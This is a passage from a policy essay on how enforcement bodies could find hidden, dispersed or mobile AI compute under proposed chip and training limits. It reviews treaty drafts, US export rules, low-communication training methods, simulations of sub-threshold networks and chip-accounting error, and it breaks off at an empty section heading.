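# Finding mobile and dispersed AI compute: how enforcement could search, and when the search is worth its cost

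## What enforcement would have to find

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train and run large AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A government that limits how many of these chips a developer can obtain, or how much computation may go into a single model, also limits how capable the developer's models can be. These limits work only if the enforcement body knows where the chips are. That body, which could be a national agency, a treaty organization or a rival state's intelligence service, has to monitor known chips and search for others.

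### Why compute, and what a data center holds

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by the abilities of the finished model, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. A rule can, however, set a limit on computation in advance.

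Chips are also easier to follow than code or data. They are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

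Cluster size becomes a worse stand-in for AI ability over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, if enforcement has to find every cluster above 16 H100s today, it would have to find clusters of about 5 next year and about 2 the year after to limit AI to the same level of ability. The group expects any tolerable verification system to last only a few years under such a trend, so its draft also restricts research on AI algorithms.

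Besides chips, a data center contains power supplies, cooling, and networking equipment that lets many chips work on one model. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the power connection and the cooling plant grow with the number of chips. An observer outside the building may be able to see the power connection and the cooling plant, even though they can't count the chips.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. People measure a model's training compute in FLOP, usually as a power of ten (10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). An H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a thousand of them draw about a megawatt (MW). Total compute is speed multiplied by time. At full theoretical speed, sixteen H100s perform about 10^22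 FLOP in a week and would need about two years to reach 10^24. Real training takes longer because it never uses the full theoretical speed.

The table below gives a sense of scale. The prices cover only the chips and are calculated from Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025. The site descriptions draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Price of the chips | What the site is like |
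|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | about $3 million | Fits in one 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | about $31 million | Cooling plant like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | about $310 million | Building of roughly 2,000 square meters with unusually heavy cooling |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | about $3.1 billion | So large that concealment is difficult |

### Known, hidden, dispersed, mobile

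A known site is a facility whose chips are on record and open to monitoring. The closest existing examples are the large data centers in the public catalogue of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these facilities house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch found candidates in public sources and confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Most of the other 85% are probably not deliberately hidden, since Epoch looked only for large facilities.

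A hidden site holds chips above the threshold without the enforcement body's knowledge. An example would be an unregistered hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 10 MW. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that this may change once governments recognize what is at stake. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them.

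The same 10,000 H100-equivalents could instead be spread over a hundred places, with 100 in each, and exchange results over ordinary networks. This is dispersed compute, and each self-contained group of chips is a node. The nodes could conceivably build one model together through low-communication training, in which they work alone for many steps between exchanges. No single node has to break a rule about size, so the enforcement body has to find the buildings and also show that they belong together.

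Mobile compute sits on a platform that can travel with the chips inside it, such as a truck, a ship or a container. One example would be a container with 100 H100-equivalents. Manufacturers sell prefabricated data centers of this size to ordinary customers.

Being mobile and being hard to find are different properties. A container that reports its position every day is mobile, but its location is known. Chips in an office block may be on nobody's list even if they haven't moved for years. If an enforcement body has trouble picking out a container, this is mostly because the container is a small object and 100 kilowatts is a small load, and the same chips would be just as hard to find in a shed. Movement makes information go out of date, so a correct report of where the chips were last month may be useless to an inspection team this week. Mobility should therefore worry the enforcement body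 most where it acts slowly on what it learns, and much less where it can respond within hours.

### Three jobs, and why search is the hard one

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three jobs for the enforcement body from this principle. The first is to keep monitored chips from misuse, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. The second is to keep new chips from escaping control, by following each one from the factory to a monitored facility. The third is to find hidden capacity, meaning chips that already exist outside the system.

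If monitoring at a known site leaves doubts, inspectors can have the power cut to the whole building. If tracking of new chips fails, governments can halt production, because only a handful of factories would have to stop. Search has no such fallback. The paper therefore expects it to be the first of these jobs to become unmanageable as the threshold falls, because smaller sites have fewer distinguishing features and there are many more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. The paper estimates that, without deliberate concealment, detection becomes much harder at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it acknowledges that this number rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

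The jobs also affect one another. If every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, the enforcement body would have to search only once, when the agreement began. Nobody has tested that assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the first two jobs to be technically solvable given a complete regime, with inspectors at the chips and tracking from the factory onward, but they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of the analysis. Actual controls are leakier. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes chip smuggling as large-scale and as undermining US export controls. As long as chips keep escaping controls, the enforcement body would have to keep searching for newly hidden ones.

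The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus mostly on monitoring chips whose location is already known, which is not the hardest part of enforcement.

### The MIRI draft and the other proposals

The MIRI draft is the strictest of the proposals that give specific numbers. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China and sets limits on both training and hardware.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the agreement ("post-training"), the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report in advance, with the training code and data, and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. (The commentary to the same article describes reporting without approval, so the draft is slightly inconsistent here.) Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without oversight. DeepSeek-V3,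 a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 limit below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and they call their numbers guesses that need more study.

The draft's hardware rules cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Each country would have 120 days to locate these clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the coalition's technical body. Other parties could ask for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

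The hardware limit exists to support the training limit. Sixteen H100s are more than private individuals normally own, so hobbyists would rarely cross the limit by accident, but few enough that an illegal training run on them would take impractically long. That reasoning fails if someone pools many small stockpiles. The draft covers this case by defining a cluster to include chips in one place, chips with fast links between them, and chips that work together over a network. A dispersed network therefore counts as a single cluster however far apart its nodes are, but inspectors would still have to find them.

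Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four set no threshold because they deal with verification methods rather than complete agreements. The other four, all from 2025, are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two also cap computing speed in FLOP per second. One H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the caps convert easily into numbers of chips.

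| Proposal | Training ban above | Training oversight from | Hardware ban above (H100-equivalents) | Hardware oversight from (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

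"Oversight" means monitoring in the MIRI draft and licensing in the proposals of Miotti and Aguirre.

The compute ceilings in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what a search has to find. At full theoretical speed, the hidden hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. It would need more than three years to pass 10^27, which gives an enforcement body much more time to find it. A strict ceiling leaves more margin for better algorithms, but much smaller sites could exceed it. A loose ceiling loses its margin as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

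### The law as it stands

None of these proposals is in force. As of early December 2026, the existing rules are mainly American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with some reversals. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China and Macau. In November, the bureau tightened the rules elsewhere.

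The November rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the US government's scale of chip performance, or about 758 H100-equivalents at 15,840 points each. Linked data centers that share work count together, so a law already in force treats separate sites as one unit, much as the MIRI draft would.

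However, the rule relies on what exporters know and obliges them to ask questions, but it does not send anyone out to search. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. These requirements are of some use against a careless cloud provider but of little use for finding chips that have already gone missing.

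Congress may add a tracking requirement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense legislation. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad, which would be a step toward a chip registry. The defense bill had not yet passed when she wrote.

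Laws in the European Union and California also require developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP to report on their models or publish safety information. These laws reach companies that operate openly, but a violator with a hidden site would not file anything.

There is even less between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology, which was to meet by November. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expect to compare methods for testing advanced models and will set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders' next meeting, Bessent also spoke of an understanding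 that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The same report says President Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

These public accounts describe no obligation on either country to search for hidden chips or to let anyone else search its territory. The duty to locate clusters within 120 days exists only in a draft that says the political will for it is missing. Only a national agency working under export law, or an intelligence service working without anyone's permission, could start searching now.

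## How small hidden compute can be and still matter

An enforcement body has to decide how small a target is worth finding before it spends anything on searching. It used to be able to ignore small sites, because engineering constraints forced anyone training a powerful model to put the chips in one place. Newer training methods have loosened that requirement, though by less than one might conclude from some of the headline numbers.

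### Why training needed one large cluster

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. To use many chips at once, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. After each batch of text, every group calculates how its parameters should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, so the copies stay identical. The amount of data they exchange each time grows with the number of parameters, and a large run needs hundreds of thousands of exchanges.

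Data center links carry 400 gigabits per second or more, which is enough for the data exchanges that training requires. A home connection uploads at around 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI (2025) calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over such connections without changing the method would take about 5,000 years, with each exchange taking about eight days. Developers therefore had to concentrate their computing power at a single site "until recently" (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026, *Pooling Europe's compute*).

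Many people in compute policy found this reassuring. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about dispersed training are overstated. They say that splitting a frontier run among several data centers would still require sites too big to keep secret, and that connecting smaller sites would take large amounts of fiber-optic cable, which governments could easily spot. The argument about cable is weaker now, because newer methods can work over ordinary internet connections.

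### Training with fewer exchanges

The basic remedy is to let each copy of the model train alone for longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, traces the idea to local SGD, which Stich analyzed in 2019. In local SGD, each copy takes H training steps before the copies average their parameters, which cuts communication by a factor of H. (Robi Rahman works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty.)

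DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, came from Douillard and colleagues in 2023. All nodes start a round with the same parameters, θ. Node r trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_r. The nodes then share only the differences, and each one updates its copy by the average:

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r)

Epoch reports that DiLoCo's developers ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Import AI (2025) covered later experiments on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, which cut total communication more than a hundredfold. The results matched predictions from smaller models.

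Nodes can also send less data by rounding each number to a few bits, transmitting only the largest changes, and carrying the remainder over to the next round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the parameters in portions while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, lets nodes work at different speeds, keeps going when some of them fail, and allows different types of chips in the same run. Seizing one node of such a network may therefore not stop the training.

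These methods normally require every node to hold the complete model. With pipeline parallelism, each node instead holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next node. Small nodes can then train a large model, but they have to communicate constantly instead of once per round. Epoch notes that this communication shrinks relative to computation as models get bigger, because communication grows in proportion to the width of the layers and computation grows with the square of the width.

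### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the largest public training run over the internet, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of compute, six times parameters times tokens, gives 4.8×10^23 FLOP. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 nodes per round and a cap of 20. Each node had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The nodes trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters that was also trained over the internet.

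Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scores higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta trained Llama-2-70B on nearly twice as many tokens, though Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in their data and training recipes. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

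The run is limited evidence about hidden training because its organizers wanted attention and coordinated the work on a public blockchain. The nodes were also big enough that the MIRI draft would have required every one to be registered, since eight B200s come to about 18 H100-equivalents by the chip speeds that Rahman uses. The run used less than half the compute at which the draft's ban begins.

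Several groups have since claimed larger training runs, usually measured by parameter count, but none has given evidence of using more training compute than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, and that it would now retrain it in public. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a 100-billion-parameter model that his company trained on single chips in five American data centers. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, which works out at about 7×10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four nodes. The network that hosted Covenant-72B has planned a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter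 Training Run* (2026), but the model it has released since, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion parameters.

A smaller run may matter more to enforcement. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards of the kind households own, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days by splitting it among themselves. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. It used about 2.6×10^22 FLOP, enough to need advance approval under the MIRI draft.

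The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch found that training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier training 5-fold. If those rates continued, the gap would close in five or six years. But Epoch doubts that volunteer networks can gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. There is little reassurance in this about a state or a rich company, because they can buy the chips instead of recruiting volunteers.

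### Rahman's simulation

Rahman simulates what such a buyer could do. The violator keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold in the MIRI draft, and connects the nodes at 100 megabits per second. The run may last up to 740 days. The program searches for the cheapest network that reaches a given amount of compute.

Rahman counts compute in two stages. He first multiplies the number of operations the chips perform in training by an efficiency factor, which accounts for the losses from spreading the work out. The result is the compute that a single cluster would have needed for the same training. If the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, he then multiplies by a second factor, because a well-designed run would have used a larger model. This gives the quality-adjusted compute, the best available measure of how good the model would be.

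The chips in 34 nodes perform about 2.7×10^25 operations. Multiplying by the efficiency factor of 0.37 leaves 10^25. The model is too small for that much training, so the second factor of about 0.63 reduces the total to 6.4×10^24.

| Single-cluster equivalent (FLOP) | Nodes | H100-equivalents in all nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed in one cluster |
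|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 | about 20 |
| 3.3×10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 112 | $6.3 million | 3.3×10^24 | about 65 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 | about 200 |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | about 9,900 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 | about 750 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 | about 2,000 |

The last column, which is not Rahman's, gives the number of chips that would do the whole job in the same 740 days if they were all in one place. It is based on the work that each node does in his two-node network.

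Rahman's own table does not support his conclusion that nodes below every proposed monitoring threshold can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The $3.8 billion network has 2.1×10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, about a third of what Epoch estimates for GPT-5 and a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's compute. The $31 million network reaches about an eightieth of Grok 4's. Rahman objects that the quality adjustment is too harsh, because developers like to train small models for longer than the textbook optimum to make them cheaper to run. This is fair for modest amounts of extra training, but the model in the largest network gets 51 times the optimal amount, which no one would choose just to make it cheaper to run.

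The claim about legal thresholds holds up better. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 count the operations that go into a model, whatever its quality, and these networks pass the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A model can also fall short of the frontier and still be harmful. The 34-node network would put about twice as much quality-adjusted compute into its model as went into DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier when it came out in December 2024.

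The result for 10^24 FLOP is the most reliable, because it needs only two nodes and hardly any extrapolation. It is also the least surprising. Each node does about 8×10^23 FLOP in 740 days, so a single node just under the registration threshold nearly reaches the MIRI ceiling by itself. This violation is cheap mainly because the run lasts two years, and dispersal adds little.

At the other end of the table, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 75,000 H100-equivalents when dispersed over 4,706 nodes, but only about 2,000 in a single cluster. Each node in the dispersed network does only about a fifteenth of the work that the same hardware does in the two-node network, presumably because it spends most of its time waiting for data over slow links. The single cluster's hardware would cost about $100 million at Rahman's prices, and the site would draw about 2 MW. A violator who wants 10^26 FLOP would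 therefore have a strong reason to risk one medium-sized hidden site, and an enforcement body with limited money should probably worry about such sites before it worries about thousands of tiny ones. For runs of around 10^25 FLOP, where dispersal only triples the cost, it has to worry about both.

These numbers depend on the hardware threshold. Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply if the nodes can be larger. Two of the proposals described earlier start oversight at about 100 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would let a violator use much more efficient nodes. Slower connections sharply increase the number of nodes needed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on chips that move.

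### How far to trust it

The two-year limit comes from a formula for how long a training run can sensibly last. If chips and algorithms are improving and budgets are growing, a developer who starts later will eventually overtake one who started early. The longest sensible run is one divided by the sum of the three growth rates. Rahman assumes that an agreement has slowed annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending, which gives 740 days. At current growth rates the same formula gives about four and a half months, while Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the limit at about nine months.

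Rahman also says his networks would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in only six months. That can't be right for the targets in the table, since each network is just large enough to reach its own target in two years. In six months the 34 nodes would perform about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, which is above the MIRI ceiling but far short of 10^25. To reach 10^25 in six months, the violator would need at least four times as many nodes. So if informants and inspections make long runs too dangerous, the enforcement body has more nodes to find, and each one it finds is a larger share of the evidence it needs.

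The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the conclusion that the thresholds can be crossed robust, but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP quite uncertain. Under more pessimistic assumptions about splitting a model over eight nodes, for example, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes would fall by about half. He also assumes that the violator has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never needs to repeat any.

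Covenant-72B served as a check on the simulation, confirming that nodes can compress their updates heavily and keep their chips busy. It did better than Rahman's original settings. It is a weaker test of model quality, because better data may largely explain how it matched a 2023 model with fewer tokens. It also had only about 17 nodes, so it doesn't show what happens with thousands.

Epoch independently estimates the loss from dispersal. It interprets the DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute, a 1.5-fold penalty. Extending the trend "naively", as Epoch puts it, gives a 6-fold penalty at 10,000 nodes. The same trend implies a penalty of about 2 for 34 nodes, compared with Rahman's 2.7, and about 5 for 4,700 nodes, compared with his 2.5. Rahman's simulation therefore gives a higher penalty than Epoch's trend for small networks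 and a lower one for the largest network, which relies on splitting the model between pairs of nodes. So the $31 million figure looks reasonable, but the $3.8 billion figure could easily be too low.

### A limit on memory

Rahman's violator benefits from a gap in the rules. Existing and proposed thresholds are based on a cluster's speed, but memory is often the tighter constraint in dispersed training. If every node must hold the complete model, the memory of one node caps the model's size. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node can stay under a speed limit and still hold a large model.

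He therefore proposes a second threshold. A cluster would have to register if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or fast memory (1,280 GB). This would reduce the largest model an unregistered node could train from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would then have to overtrain a small model or split a bigger one between nodes, and either would be less efficient. MIRI has already added this change to its draft.

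Rahman's paper estimates that the limit raises the cost of training a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April blog post that preceded the full research report, says it "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. Both say that the violator would need about five times as many nodes. The two cost figures may refer to runs of different sizes, but the higher one is hard to reconcile with Rahman's results. The nodes in that paper's cheapest networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already have exactly 1,280 GB, so the limit would not change their cost. The 50% figure is safer for planning.

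Even so, the limit looks worth having. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers stay below it, so it would burden few innocent owners. Running five times as many nodes also requires more purchases and more staff, which investigators can follow up. But the limit may not stay useful for long. Orion-100B trained a model of 100 billion parameters on single-chip nodes, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, by compressing the intermediate results 64-fold. The test was brief and used good connections between data centers, but if the technique works in long runs, memory will constrain a violator much less.

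### Running a finished model

So far we have discussed searching for training runs. But a violator may already have a finished model, perhaps because it trained one before the rules took effect or because someone published one. Detecting that the violator is running this model is a different problem from detecting training.

Nodes that train together have to keep exchanging updates for months, so an inspector who finds one node may be able to trace others. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. If a violator wants only a few copies, one small site is enough, and finding it may not lead inspectors to any other site.

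Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. In Rahman's simulation, a node with 1,280 GB can train a model of at most 91 billion parameters, or about 14 bytes per parameter. Running a model can take as little as one byte per parameter plus some working space. DeepSeek-V3 would then occupy around 670 GB, about half the memory limit, so the limit would not prevent this. Rahman counts it as an advantage that ordinary cloud machines for running models fall below the limit.

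The amount of compute needed to run a model at scale gives some protection against misuse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that releasing a model's parameters does not make its abilities available to everyone, because using it on a large scale takes specialized hardware that most people can't afford. Rahman cites an estimate that developers use as much compute running a model over its lifetime as training it, to within a factor of ten. A violator who wanted to serve millions of users, or replace a large workforce, would need a site big enough to search for. But 16 H100-equivalents might be plenty for a violator who wanted a handful of copies for a single harmful project, and no search method is likely to pick out a site that small by its power use or heat.

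The line between small and large operations is also moving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Some of that gain probably comes from newer chips, so a hidden stockpile of old chips would not get all of it.

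Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. Developers use it to improve a finished model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the best attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and the nodes that do this can tolerate slow connections because they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch describes a run called INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes produced attempts and used four times as much compute as the nodes that did the training. The run may not have improved the model, since Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the result seems to do worse than the model it started from. If the method can be made to work, a violator could start from a published model and skip the phase of training that is hardest to disperse. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by setting a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training.

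### The falling threshold

All these sizes are for current algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. If that rate continued and the improvements worked equally well in dispersed training, the 34-node network could produce a model as good as Grok 4 in about four years. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under an agreement, it would take nearly eleven. Slowing algorithmic research could therefore, in theory, delay a network of this size from reaching that level by about seven years, giving the enforcement body more time to find it. No one has shown that an agreement could slow research that much, and a violator's own researchers would presumably continue their work.

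In a paper outlined in MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers, Peter Barnett concludes that effective restrictions may become unworkable if governments wait too long. He recommends that they start tracking existing and newly made chips now.

The trend also limits how long a search can take. Suppose an enforcement body sets out to find every hidden cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents, the size that reaches 10^26 FLOP in two years, and needs three years to cover the country. With a threefold improvement each year, about 75 H100-equivalents could do by the end of the search what 2,000 could do at the start.

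## Counting chips to estimate what is missing

An enforcement body that knows how many AI chips exist, and where most of them are, can subtract the chips it has located from the total to work out how many it still has to find. This costs much less than flying aircraft or sending inspectors, and it helps the body decide how much to search. But both numbers are very large, so a small counting mistake in either can greatly change the result.

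### The chip balance

The calculation has three inputs:

missing = produced − retired − located

"Produced" covers every chip ever made that falls under the rules. The best source is the manufacturers' records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging step in making AI chips, with no alternative at comparable scale. Packaging records could therefore be used to check the first count. Anyone without access to these records has to infer production from sales figures and typical prices, which is much less exact.

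"Retired" covers chips that have broken down or been scrapped. This is probably the worst-documented number, because owners have had little reason to report it. A violator could also easily hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, so the enforcement body should subtract only chips whose destruction it can confirm.

"Located" covers chips that an inspector or a monitoring system has found at a particular site. This count can be too high if chips move between sites during the survey and inspectors count them twice, or too low if inspectors miss some in a storeroom.

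The example below starts from the world total of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The other amounts and all the errors are invented for illustration.

| Term | Amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | ±404,000 (2%) |
| Retired | 0.6 million | ±200,000 |
| Located | 19.0 million | ±190,000 (1%) |
| Missing | 0.6 million | ±490,000 |

If the three errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 490,000 chips. So even though the enforcement body has accounted for 94% of all chips and made only modest mistakes, the number missing could be anywhere from about 110,000 to 1.1 million, enough to fill between 11 and 109 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. If all three errors ran in the same direction, they would add up to nearly 800,000, which is more than the estimate of missing chips.

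Most of the error comes from the production count. An error of 2% on 20.2 million is about 400,000 chips, enough to fill forty sites of 10,000 chips each. Halving that error would cut the combined error to about 340,000, while halving the error on located chips would only cut it to about 460,000. An enforcement body in this position should spend money first on getting the factories' records.

Serial numbers would help even more. If manufacturers hand over a list of every chip they have made, the enforcement body can match it against the chips inspectors find. This almost eliminates the production error and identifies which chips are missing and the last known buyer of each. Investigators can then start with those buyers, which they couldn't do if they only had the total number of missing chips.

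### Knowing the owner and knowing the place

Real data are much patchier than the example. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The 15% of chips in identified facilities comes to about 3 million.

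| What the public data show | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facility identified | 3.0 million | 15% |
| Owner traced, facility not identified | 12.7 million | 63% |
| Attributed to China | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Smaller or unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |

(The second row assumes that every chip in an identified facility also has a traced owner.)

The number of missing chips is 4.5 million if knowing the owner is enough, and about 17 million if the enforcement body needs an address, as inspectors do. The difference is the 12.7 million chips in the second row. Most of these should be easy to locate, at least in countries that cooperate, because a government can require a large cloud company to say where its chips are.

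Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million as well, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound isn't very informative for a single site, because a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and could hardly escape notice. The figure is more useful as a rough total for all hidden sites, since a million chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000. Even as a total it could be too low, because a chip counts as accounted for once a company has bought it, and some companies have allegedly passed chips on.

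Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but their numbers are probably H100-equivalents. Two figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, help check this. The report equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. It also says that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten give for China.

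The unit matters because chips differ in computing power. In the smuggling report's list of cases, an A100, an older Nvidia chip, counts as about a third of an H100, while a batch of mostly newer B200s averages more than two H100-equivalents per chip. Inspectors count physical chips, but compute thresholds and power draw depend on H100-equivalents. A balance that mixes the two units could be wrong by far more than 2%, so the enforcement body has to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips.

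The figures also seem to describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Epoch's latest figure for a year's growth in computing capacity is 2.6-fold. If the 20.2 million H100-equivalents have grown by that much, the total is now above 50 million. A 2% error would then be about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 each. As the stock grows, the enforcement body would have to count more accurately each year to keep the error the same size.

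### What smuggling adds

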